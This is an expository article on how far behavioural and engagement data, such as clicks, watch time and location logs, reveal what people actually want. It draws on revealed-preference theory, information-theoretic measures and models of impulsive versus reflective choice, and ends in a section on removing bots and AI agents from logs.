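# Behavioural and engagement data as a measure of human preferences and influence

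## What behavioural data is and why it is counted as human input

Behavioural data is the record that apps, websites, vehicles and other devices keep of what people do, such as the links they open, the videos they finish and the roads they drive. When devices record continuously without asking the person anything, the data forms a behavioural data stream. Online platforms feed these streams into recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos, products or advertisements each user sees. Makers of AI assistants collect similar data when users rate answers.

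People click on things they want, but they also click out of habit or by mistake, and they can only click on what the platform shows them. Companies often describe the resulting behavioural data as people telling a system what they want. That description is attractive because the data is cheap to collect, covers nearly everyone who uses the product and requires no effort from users. How much of a given stream of data expresses what people want therefore needs to be measured, and the answer helps show how much say people have over the systems around them.

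### What platforms and devices record

A clickstream is the sequence of things a person does inside a site or app. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, uses one that records a timestamp, user, session, event name and article for each event. A typical event amounts to "this user, in this session, opened this article at 8.14". After removing duplicates, the researchers had 471,027 events, of which 17,512 (under 4 per cent) were clicks.

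*VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) is a public log of viewing times from VK, a Russian social network. It covers 40.8 billion occasions on which VK's short-video service showed a clip to one of 10 million users. Each entry gives the number of seconds the user watched, which is 21 on average. The log adds repeat viewings together, so 40 seconds may mean one viewing of a forty-second clip or four viewings of a ten-second one.

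Reactions are much rarer. Users in the VK log liked 2.9 per cent of the clips they saw, shared 0.6 per cent and disliked 0.03 per cent, or about 99 likes for every dislike. That ratio is poor evidence that users enjoyed nearly everything, since most of the time they pressed nothing. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that only about 29 per cent of users on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, had given negative feedback on even one video, for instance with the "Do not recommend" button. Users in the study's final sample had watched an average of 7,417 videos. All such recorded reactions to content, including clicks and watching time, are usually called engagement signals.

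Phones and cars supply location and motion data. The FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, alleged in January 2025 that General Motors had recorded the precise position of some drivers every three seconds (1,200 times in an hour's drive), along with every instance of hard braking, late-night driving and speeding. According to the complaint, GM sold the data without drivers' consent to agencies whose reports insurers used to set rates. GM settled, and the FTC's final order bars it for five years from disclosing such data to consumer reporting agencies. Very probably none of these drivers braked to express something, and some did not know they had joined the programme that collected the data.

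ChatGPT and its rivals put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. A user who presses one is usually judging the reply on purpose, so the rating is partly like a survey answer, even though it is logged like any other click.

### Inside one record, and how many there are

The VK log is a good place to look at a single record, because its makers published the whole layout.

| Field | What it records | Size in bits |
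|---|---|---|
| User, video | Two anonymous identification numbers | 64 |
| Place, platform, client | Feed or search, operating system, program used | 24 |
| Watch time | Seconds, up to 255 | 8 |
| Like, dislike, share, bookmark, visit to the author's profile, opening of comments | Yes or no for each | 6 |

At these sizes, one row takes at least 102 bits. Of those, 88 identify the user, the video and the setting, and 14 describe what the user did.

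VK cut down each row for public release, and companies' working records contain more. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes records at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, that join a user and a timestamp to features such as the item's identifier, its category and the user's reactions. The number of feature columns there has grown from dozens to hundreds. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (OneRec Team, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's shopping records include products the user only saw, as well as clicks, additions to the basket and purchases. The team released the histories of half a million users, with an average of 1,466 records each. *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a short-video platform's log of more than 500 billion interactions that filled about 200 terabytes, or roughly 400 bytes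 (3,200 bits) per interaction.

Engineers decide how much behaviour each record covers and, to some extent, how many records there are. ByteDance's system typically processes data one day at a time. At the end of the day, it can merge a user's separate encounters with the same item into one record, keeping the longest watch time and every type of action taken. If someone watches a clip for two seconds and later that day watches it for five, the merged record shows five seconds.

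Even so, the totals are large. *UniFormer* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou generates more than 50 billion interaction logs a day from over 400 million daily users, or about 125 per person. For one family of applications, ByteDance keeps about 18 petabytes of user history (18 million gigabytes, counting two copies) in each of three regions. Its recommendation models used 50 past actions per user in 2023 and 100,000 in 2025. By September 2026, some of its systems retained up to 800,000.

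Some headline figures, however, include more than human behaviour. BigDATAwire (2025), a trade publication, reported that LinkedIn's messaging systems take in 32 trillion records a day, or 17 petabytes, at a company with 1.2 billion users. That is about 27,000 records per user per day, far more than anyone could produce by clicking. The count is this high because it covers the messages LinkedIn's systems send each other, only some of which record user behaviour.

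### Why companies read behaviour as preference

In July 2026, engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote that people come to its apps "expressing preference with every scroll". They were introducing research on matching users with advertisements, which helps explain the idea's appeal. Purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for are scarce, as the engineers note, but scrolls are plentiful. If a scroll counts as a preference, the company has billions of preferences to learn from. An earlier post (Meta, 2025) took a narrower view, calling meaningful signals such as clicks and conversions (purchases, for example) "very sparse" among the billions of daily interactions between users and advertisements.

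Meta's explanations for ordinary users alternate between describing what people want and what they will engage with. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which Meta updated in June 2026, says the ranking step is meant to match posts more closely to "your preferences". It says the models predict what users will find "most relevant and valuable", and in the next sentence that the same models select what users are "most likely to engage with". The models' inputs include how many seconds a user viewed posts on each topic, whose posts the user has screenshotted in the past 180 days, and the distance to an event.

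For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists ten predictions. Eight concern watching, clicking, liking or moving on to the next video. The other two are whether the user will hide the video and whether the user will ask to see less like it. Those two let viewers express dissatisfaction, but judging by VK and Kuaishou, viewers probably use such buttons very rarely.

Reports to investors and the public use the same measure. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) presents a 7 per cent rise in views of Facebook posts and a 20 per cent rise in time spent on Threads, its text-based network, as examples of the value that AI brings to users and businesses. The figures would look the same whether users got more out of the apps or merely found it harder to stop using them.

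Netflix is more guarded about engagement, which its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls "one proxy" for the health of the business. Its members watched 96 billion hours in the second half of 2025, a little under 300 hours per paid membership. *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes engagement as the moment when people press play and stay to watch, and adds that Netflix measures the quality of the experience as well as the hours. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, Peters acknowledged that some hours of television change a viewer's life while others hardly matter, and he claimed only "incremental progress" in accounting for that difference in how Netflix manages its business.

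Still, there is a decent argument that people's choices are better evidence of their preferences than their statements are. Watching a film takes an evening the viewer could have spent on something else, while answering a survey requires no such sacrifice. People also forget what they did, present themselves as more high-minded than they are, and often cannot describe their tastes. However, they sometimes disown their choices minutes later.

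### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A woman might plan to be in bed by eleven, but then watch all six minutes of a video about a quarrel between two celebrities and regret it.

Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chose or did. By that standard she wanted the video, because she could have left at any time but stayed to the end. The log doesn't record whether she regretted it. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when someone asks. At ten past eleven, annoyed with herself, she may well say that she never wants to see another video like it. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. On Sunday morning, looking over how she spent the month's evenings, she might conclude that she doesn't mind watching gossip on the train but does mind losing sleep to it.

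A recommender that followed her viewing would offer her more of these videos. One that followed her late-night answer would offer none, and one that followed her Sunday view would offer some, earlier in the day. An ordinary viewing log contains direct evidence only for the first policy. It may contain indirect evidence for the others, since she might, for example, close the app abruptly after videos she regrets. Somebody can check whether it does by asking her.

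### Measuring the connection in bits

Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a way to express how much one thing reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty of a variable. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit. For a yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" with probability $p$, the formula becomes

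$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes predictable. The likes in the VK log show how far entropy can differ from storage. Each like takes one bit to store. But users like only 2.9 per cent of clips, so an observer who knows that rate and nothing else faces about 0.19 bits of uncertainty each time. For dislikes the figure is about 0.004.

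Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that an observer loses by learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. When $X$ and $Y$ are independent, knowing $Y$ does not reduce the uncertainty about $X$, so the mutual information is zero.

Now suppose a user sees 100 posts, endorses half of them and clicks on half of them, and her clicks match her endorsements on 60 of them. A match means that she clicked on a post she endorses or passed over one she does not. She must then have clicked on 30 posts she endorses and 20 she does not, and passed over 20 she endorses and 30 she does not.

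Before seeing her clicks, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether she endorses a given post. A click raises the probability of endorsement from 0.5 to 0.6, and passing the post over lowers it to 0.4. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is $h(0.6) = h(0.4) \approx 0.971$ bits, so each decision to click or not gives the observer $1 - h(0.6) \approx 0.03$ bits of information about what she endorses. If the posts are treated as independent, all 100 decisions together give about 2.9 bits, whereas 100 truthful answers about whether she endorses each post would give 100.

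| Matches in 100 | Bits about endorsement per click decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.03 |
| 70 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 |

With 40 matches in 100, the mutual information is again 0.03, because an observer who knows that someone tends to click on what she disapproves of can learn just as much from her clicks. Mutual information measures how much an observer could learn, but not whether a platform uses that knowledge in her favour.

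To do this calculation for a real platform, a researcher needs direct evidence of what users want, usually survey answers, to compare with the behaviour. This evidence is the benchmark, and a data stream's preference content is the mutual information between the stream and the chosen benchmark. File size does not measure preference content, because the same user action can be stored in records of very different sizes. The 0.03 bits in the example would be roughly one part in 110,000 of a 3,200-bit record like the one on the short-video platform, but one part in 3,500 of a 102-bit VK row.

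Much of the behavioural data a platform collects is unnecessary even for its own purposes. Chen, Wang and colleagues condensed the first 1,948 interactions in a user's history into 20 learned summaries, kept the latest 100 interactions unchanged, and reached 107 per cent of the accuracy of a model that read the full history. They attributed such gains to removing noise, such as accidental clicks. However, they tested how well the model predicted the user's next item, so the result does not measure what users endorse.

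Suppose someone tallies human input to society in bits, perhaps out of concern that people are gradually losing influence over society. A vote between two candidates would count as at most one bit. One row of the VK log would count as 102 bits if measured by storage, and Kuaishou alone adds 50 billion records a day. The person would have to decide whether these streams count as human input at all and, if so, for how much.

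## Choosing a standard for what people want

How much information behavioural data carries about a person's preferences depends on the standard chosen for those preferences. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who saw 100 posts and clicked on half of them, is asked after each post whether she is glad it was in her feed, and her answers match her clicks for 80 of the posts. On Sunday she reviews the same posts at leisure, and her judgements match her clicks for only 60. If she approves of half the posts on both occasions, each decision to click or not carries 0.28 bits about her first set of answers and 0.03 bits about her second, a nearly tenfold difference from the same log.

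A researcher who used the clicks themselves as the standard would find 100 matches in 100, and a full bit per decision. Nothing the user said or did could lower that figure, so the measurement would be uninformative. Measuring how far behaviour expresses what people want requires some other evidence of what they want, unless there is nothing to find beyond the behaviour, as some economists have argued since the 1930s.

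### The case for choices themselves

The American economist Paul Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), set out to explain demand without referring to satisfaction, which nobody could measure. He worked from purchases. If someone buys basket $x$ when she could have afforded basket $y$, she reveals a preference for $x$. To be consistent, she must then never buy $y$ when she can afford $x$. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she buys $x$ at prices $a$ and a different basket $y$ at prices $b$, it requires that

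$$a\cdot x \ge a\cdot y \;\Rightarrow\; b\cdot x > b\cdot y$$

Suppose cinema tickets cost £4 and coffees £2, and a shopper spends £12 on two tickets and two coffees. She could have bought one ticket and four coffees for the same money. The next month tickets cost £2 and coffees £4, and she spends £18 on one ticket and four coffees, although her earlier basket would have cost only £12. No stable ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases. Purchases can therefore show that someone's preferences are inconsistent, which makes the theory testable. But the test only checks consistency, so a person who reliably buys things she regrets will pass it.

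The usual argument for trusting choices over survey answers is that people have to give something up when they choose. By this argument, some behavioural records deserve much more weight than others. Buying a car takes months of income, while watching one more clip on VK takes 21 seconds on average. If giving something up is what makes behaviour believable, scrolling to another clip is only slightly more believable than a survey answer.

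Philosophers still argue about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourism, on which preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour, from mentalism, on which they are real phenomena that, like electrons, scientists cannot observe directly. They defend mentalism. Critics of behaviourism point out that choices depend on beliefs. If a man taps a small cross to close an advertisement, but the cross is a disguised link to the advertiser's page, his tap does not show any interest in the product.

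Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this. She accepts that economists need to consider the agent's mind when they describe the agent's options, but argues that they can still treat preferences themselves as essentially behavioural. On that view, the man chose "close the advertisement", and the log misdescribes his choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different complaint, that a preference defined by choices cannot explain them. She rejects the account of explanation behind that complaint. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent defences fail. Even if Thoma is right, her concession matters for behavioural data, because a click log records what the software did in response to a tap, which only sometimes matches what the user thought she was choosing.

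Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, raised a different problem in *Rational Fools* (1977). Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first politely invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, so his choice would have been a poor guide to which apple he would enjoy more. Sen used "commitment" to mean acting on a principle even at the expense of one's own welfare. A person's choices may reflect her welfare, her principles or social pressure, and a single ranking drawn from those choices does not separate the three.

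In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen added that the other options on offer can change what a choice means. A guest might decline the last apple in a bowl out of politeness but take one if there are two. Her choices violate the usual consistency conditions, even though they are easy to understand.

### When choices are poor evidence of interests

Much of this dispute is about how to explain choices, but judging whether a platform serves its users also requires asking whether the choices are good for the people making them. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) separate revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They are willing to treat the two as identical when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less willing when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares,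 since surveys show that workers on average think those shares are safer than a diversified fund.

They list five warning signs that the two kinds of preference may differ:

- the person accepted a default without actively choosing;
- the decision was complicated;
- the person had little experience of the consequences;
- somebody was marketing one of the options;
- the costs and benefits fell at different times.

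Defaults can change what people do even when their wishes are similar. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a pension plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the same companies enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. It is hard to believe that the employees' wishes differed by that much. A feed that starts the next video by itself also relies on a default, and viewers often don't feel the ill effects of watching until the next morning.

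Beshears and colleagues still use behaviour as evidence of what people want. They suggest removing the default and requiring an active choice. When one company told new employees to decide within 30 days, enrolment was between the rates under the two defaults, somewhat closer to the automatic one. They also suggest giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, and most of them are presumably making mistakes, since few people would knowingly pay $30 to be late with a bill. Experience may teach users of a feed less, because they don't get a bill when they waste an hour.

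### Asking at different times

Economists have traditionally dismissed survey answers because giving an answer has no consequences for the respondent. Beshears and colleagues reply that a good theory should explain both what people do and what they say, and that people try to impress others through their actions as well as their answers. They cite figures that 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but started again. A researcher who looked only at these smokers' purchases would conclude that they wanted to go on smoking. However, people do not act on some of their stated intentions. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

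The timing of the question matters a good deal. Answers given immediately after a video are the easiest to collect, and they refer to a definite item that the viewer remembers well. But she is still in the mood she watched it in and hasn't yet felt any of the consequences. At eleven at night, for example, she may give five stars to a video of celebrities quarrelling because she is enjoying it.

Later regret or approval reflects the lost sleep, but it has its own distortions, because by then the pleasure is over and only the downsides are fresh. People may say they regret watching gossip because they feel they ought to, even if the half hour did them good. Asking people the next day whether a particular video was worth the time probably reduces this problem compared with asking whether they waste too much time online, because they are less likely to answer with a general opinion about social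 media.

Choices made in advance, such as a list of films to watch later, are appealing because they are real choices made away from the temptation of the moment. However, people do not always follow them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight.

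Beshears and colleagues explain how such reversals can arise with a simple calculation. Suppose a worthwhile activity costs 4 units of effort and yields 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives anything that is not immediate half its full weight. When she plans ahead, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future:

$$-\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(6)=+1$$

When the time comes, she feels the effort in full:

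$$-4+\tfrac12(6)=-1$$

So she plans to do it and then never does. Her plan and her later refusal are both choices, and revealed preference gives no reason to favour either. Many people would side with the plan because it weighs costs and benefits equally, but plans can be wrong too. For example, someone who queues up three documentaries on Saturday may not have foreseen how tired she would be on Wednesday.

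The remaining candidate is considered judgement, or reflective preference. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the…*, define a considered preference as the choice someone would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. It can also include wishes that users cannot express by clicking, such as wanting public debate to support democracy.

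The drawback is that nobody has a record of such judgements, so researchers have to create the conditions for them, and how they inform people may influence what those people conclude. A little information is often not enough. Beshears and colleagues cite an experiment in which a two-page survey told employees they were missing out on their employer's matching contributions, but this did not get them to enrol. Beshears and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to people who know the subject well and have no conflict of interest, which is reasonable for pensions but less so for matters of taste such as comedy.

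### Two selves and one record of the visit

The difference between momentary and considered preferences would matter less if platforms could infer one from the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to show why this is difficult. Their platform sincerely wants to make users happy, but it sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's valuation as the user's own. It makes these assumptions:

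- Items arrive one after another. While the reflective self is interested, each is worth $v$ on average. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what the user would otherwise be doing.
- After each item the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to leave.
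- The reflective self can foresee how visits go on average, and opens the app only if a visit is worth it.

On average, the reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$. The average length of a visit $T$ and its value $S$ to the reflective self are therefore

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

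as long as the value is not negative. If it is, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose $v=4$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$. She wants five items, each worth 3 more than the alternative. Now suppose the platform makes its content steadily harder to put down without making it better.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self ($p$) | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
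| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9375 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that ran experiments and kept whatever lengthened visits would move down the table. Engagement would quadruple while the value of a visit to the user fell from 15 to nothing, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only $p$ changes in this way, the setting with the most engagement gives the user no benefit.

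Even a complete record of how long users stay would not reveal the problem. The user in the second row and another with $q=0.5$ and $p=0.8$ both average six items per visit, but a visit is worth 14 to the user in the second row and only 2 to the other user, who wants two items and then watches four more on impulse. The formula for visit lengths treats $p$ and $q$ symmetrically, so the two users have exactly the same mixture of long and short visits.

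Content that hooks people can also benefit them. If each increase of 0.1 in $p$ also raised an item's value by 0.08, the first user's benefit would rise from 15 at $p=0$ to 16 at $p=0.5$, then decline. Impulse is also not the only problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can rise because content takes longer to give people what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces a single short video.

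The model assumes that the reflective self is right. Someone who is too strict with herself might disagree with this on her days off. The model also cannot show how often real feeds resemble the lower rows of the table. A later section covers the field evidence on that question.

Anwar and colleagues also model a conflict between impulse and judgement, but they look at which item people choose rather than how long they stay. They give each item an enrichment value $u$, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value $t$, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score $\lambda u+(1-\lambda)t$, where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to enrichment and the options include whatever else she could be doing. They assume that people reflect more when rating than when choosing, so her later ratings use the same formula with a higher $\lambda$.

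Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates, and that her alternative tonight is online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| Gambling | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

A service that followed her ratings would offer the documentary, and she would gamble instead. One that followed her clicks would offer the cat video. The best choice is to offer only the science show, because she would choose the cat video if it were also on the screen. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform's mistake is to prolong visits. Here it can also go wrong by recommending worthy things that nobody watches. If her alternative were revising for an exam instead of gambling, the best recommendation might be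 something dull enough that she would go back to revising.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 simulated items, and then on real film ratings from MovieLens, though they had to simulate the clicks. The method gave users more enrichment than the alternatives in every scenario they reported. The simulated users made choices in the way the model assumes, so the results are evidence that the method works if the model is right, but not that real people choose that way.

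### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

Even a platform with data of every kind, not just visit lengths, could not work out what its users want without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as having a goal and a planner that turns the goal into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. An observer can see the actions but not the goal or the planner.

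Many pairs of a goal and a planner produce the same actions. A woman who watches gossip videos late at night may want to watch them and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to sleep and have poor self-control. She might even hate the videos and be perfectly irrational, always doing what she likes least. For any goal, one can construct a planner that ignores the goal and produces the actions she took, so behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.

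Collecting more data does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any company will ever know.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A slightly longer program can reverse both the goal and the planner in a sensible pair, which leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Some of the simplest pairs are also useless, such as the one in which the person wants to do exactly whatever she does. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of someone's biases would take a longer program, so preferring simplicity would lead an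 observer away from it.

They give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she has judged from his confidence that he will. The call fits both explanations, although the goals are opposites. An observer could watch Alice in other games, but would still rely on assumptions about how people like her think.

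Someone who watches videos all evening may be enjoying them, or she may be unable to stop. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for opposite recommendations. Some other explanations of the same behaviour are implausible, such as the idea that users are perfectly irrational.

Sheer volume does cure one kind of error. Suppose a user, on reflection, would endorse opening 30 of every 100 gossip posts she sees. If her only mistakes are slips, she might open five that she did not want and miss five that she did. She still opens 30 on average, and the share she opens becomes a better estimate of the share she endorses as the posts accumulate. Suppose instead that lurid thumbnails reliably get her to open an extra 20, so that she opens 50. With $n$ posts, a true share $s$, and an observed share that is too high by $b$ on average, the typical error (the root mean square) is

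$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{(s+b)(1-s-b)}{n}}$$

if each post counts as an independent observation. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

| Posts in the log | Typical error with slips that cancel out | Typical error with lurid thumbnails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 20.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 20.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 20.0 points |

With click data on a million posts, the platform would be almost certain that she wants to open half of them, and it would be wrong by 20 percentage points. Truthful answers about six randomly chosen posts would be slightly more accurate, with a typical error of about 19 points.

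Pooling users' data helps only if their errors at least partly cancel out. Beshears and colleagues make this point about retirement savings. They think holding too much of the employer's stock is probably an error that many workers share, so averaging across workers would preserve it. Even when errors cancel out, the average hides differences between people.

Behavioural data from feeds may contain systematic errors. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so systems that learn from behaviour give them too much weight. If she is right, adding more records of the same kind would make platforms' estimates more precise without correcting this error.

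### What can narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few minimal assumptions about people's goals and planning, the rest could be inferred from data. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses every day and often agree, so they must share some beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The researchers call these beliefs normative assumptions because observation alone cannot justify them.

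Relying on surveys requires a modest assumption, that people mostly mean what they say when they have no reason to lie. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so without this assumption a stubborn enough observer could explain away any answer. With it, a single question can distinguish the two users who both watched six items per visit, because one would say they had wanted five on average and the other would say two. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms compare wanted and actual use in this way to find out how strongly their content hooks people. They warn against simply minimising unwanted use, because it is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

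Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. In the example with the cat video, clicks and ratings put the three programmes in opposite orders, and they use such disagreements to estimate temptation. Their method also requires asking users how worthwhile their activities away from the platform are. Platforms can ask only a small share of users about a small share of items, but they can train models to predict the other answers. A later section examines the errors in these predictions.

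Direct answers are also an imperfect standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. This is a reason to vary the order and ask more than once, but it does not make click data less biased, even in large quantities.

For most feeds, the best working benchmark is probably what users say a day or so later about items chosen at random from everything they saw. By then the impulse has passed, and these answers are practical to collect in useful numbers. Considered judgement is a better standard in principle, and researchers can check the working benchmark against it by giving a smaller group time and information. Either standard will do if the two agree, but if they disagree, researchers should report the preference content under each, because a single figure would hide the choice of which of the user's opinions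 to count.

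## Measuring how much of a data stream comes from human choices

Much of a raw behavioural log has nothing to do with people. Clocks, phones and servers produce part of it, and automated programs produce another part. Before comparing the log with survey answers, a researcher needs to isolate the sequence of human actions and estimate its entropy. That entropy is a ceiling on preference content, because a stream cannot carry more information about people's wishes than it contains in total. If $X$ is what someone endorses and $Y$ is what she did, then

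$$I(X;Y)\le H(Y)$$

If an hour of a user's browsing contains 100 bits of information, no analysis of that hour can yield 1,000 bits about the user's preferences. The researcher knows this limit before running a survey.

### Cleaning the log

Duplicates are the easiest to remove. An app may send the same event twice when a connection drops, so one tap appears as two. Device details such as the operating system take up space in every record but rarely change, so they add almost no information after the first record.

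Timestamps are less straightforward because people choose when to act. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the minute in which someone opened an article holds at most 10.5 bits. A timestamp accurate to the millisecond can hold 26.4 bits, but the extra 16 bits mostly reflect how fast the person's finger moved and how long the software took to respond. Researchers usually use timestamps to put events in order, then round or discard them.

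Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*, did this with the browsing histories of 2,148 Germans who had agreed to install tracking software on their computers. One version of each history lists the site where the user spent the most time during each minute of activity. Another lists the sites in the order the user visited them, however long she stayed. If she spends seven minutes on email, nine on a video site and one more on email, the minute-by-minute version has 17 entries and the list of visits has three. Which version to use depends on whether staying on a site counts as a new decision every minute.

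### Removing bots and AI agents

Automated visitors are harder to remove, and by some measures they now outnumber people on the open web. In June 2026, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, put the automated share of requests for web content at 57.5 per cent, though he called the classification "a bit messy", according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published in September, also puts the automated share of traffic to its customers' sites above half. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 53 per cent for 2025, up from 51 per cent a year earlier.

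AI bots account for a smaller part, 13 per cent of web traffic according to data from the company 51Degrees (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). Tech Times attributes the growth in automated traffic to AI agents, programs that browse and carry out tasks for their users. However, *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises an analysis of more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025, in which agents were a tiny percentage of the total. Programs collecting training data made up 68 per cent of AI-driven traffic. Agents may have become much more common since then, but most automated traffic probably still comes from other kinds of bot.

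A request for a page also differs from a like or a share. On Wikimedia's sites, which include Wikipedia, bots generated about 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve but only about 35 per cent of page views. Their share of likes inside an app that requires a login may be lower still. But 65.3 per cent of 21,491 popular websites let in all ten bots in tests by the security company DataDome, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). AI requests to login pages also rose eightfold in six months.

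Bots can distort engagement figures in either direction, even when human behaviour stays the same. Suppose people view a news page 1,000 times and click on its main story 100 times, a rate of 10 per cent. If bots make up 57.5 per cent of all views and never click, the measured rate falls to 4.3 per cent. If the bots follow every link, it rises to 62 per cent.

Agents are a special case because a person sends them. Tech Times contrasts a shopper who opens five tabs to compare cameras with an agent that can open thousands of pages for the same task. Suppose that 995 shoppers open five pages each and another five send agents that open 1,000 pages each. The five shoppers who use agents, 0.5% of the total, then account for about half of the page views.

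Deleting the agents' visits would remove these five people from the data, and counting every page would give them 200 times the weight of everyone else. It would be better to record what they asked for. "Find me a quiet camera for birdwatching under £500" has 50 characters, which is roughly 50 bits at the common estimate of one bit per character for English. If the agent has no other information about the shopper, the thousand pages it opens cannot reveal more about her wishes than her request did.

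Platforms often cannot tell who is behind a visit. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* explains that legitimate and malicious automation are hard to distinguish because they use the same channels. One solution is to study known people. Kulshrestha and colleagues thought bots were unlikely in their data because the company that recruited the users monitored their activity closely and surveyed them often.

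### Three ways to measure uncertainty

Suppose a woman's cleaned log contains 16 visits to websites:

mail, news, mail, video, mail, news, mail, shop, mail, news, mail, shop, mail, news, mail, video

Studies of browsing and location data commonly use three measures of entropy, which differ in how much an observer knows about her habits.

The simplest measure of uncertainty considers only the number of places a person visits. If there are $N$ places and no reason to expect one more than another, the uncertainty about each visit is $\log_2 N$ bits. For a person who visits four places, this is 2 bits per visit.

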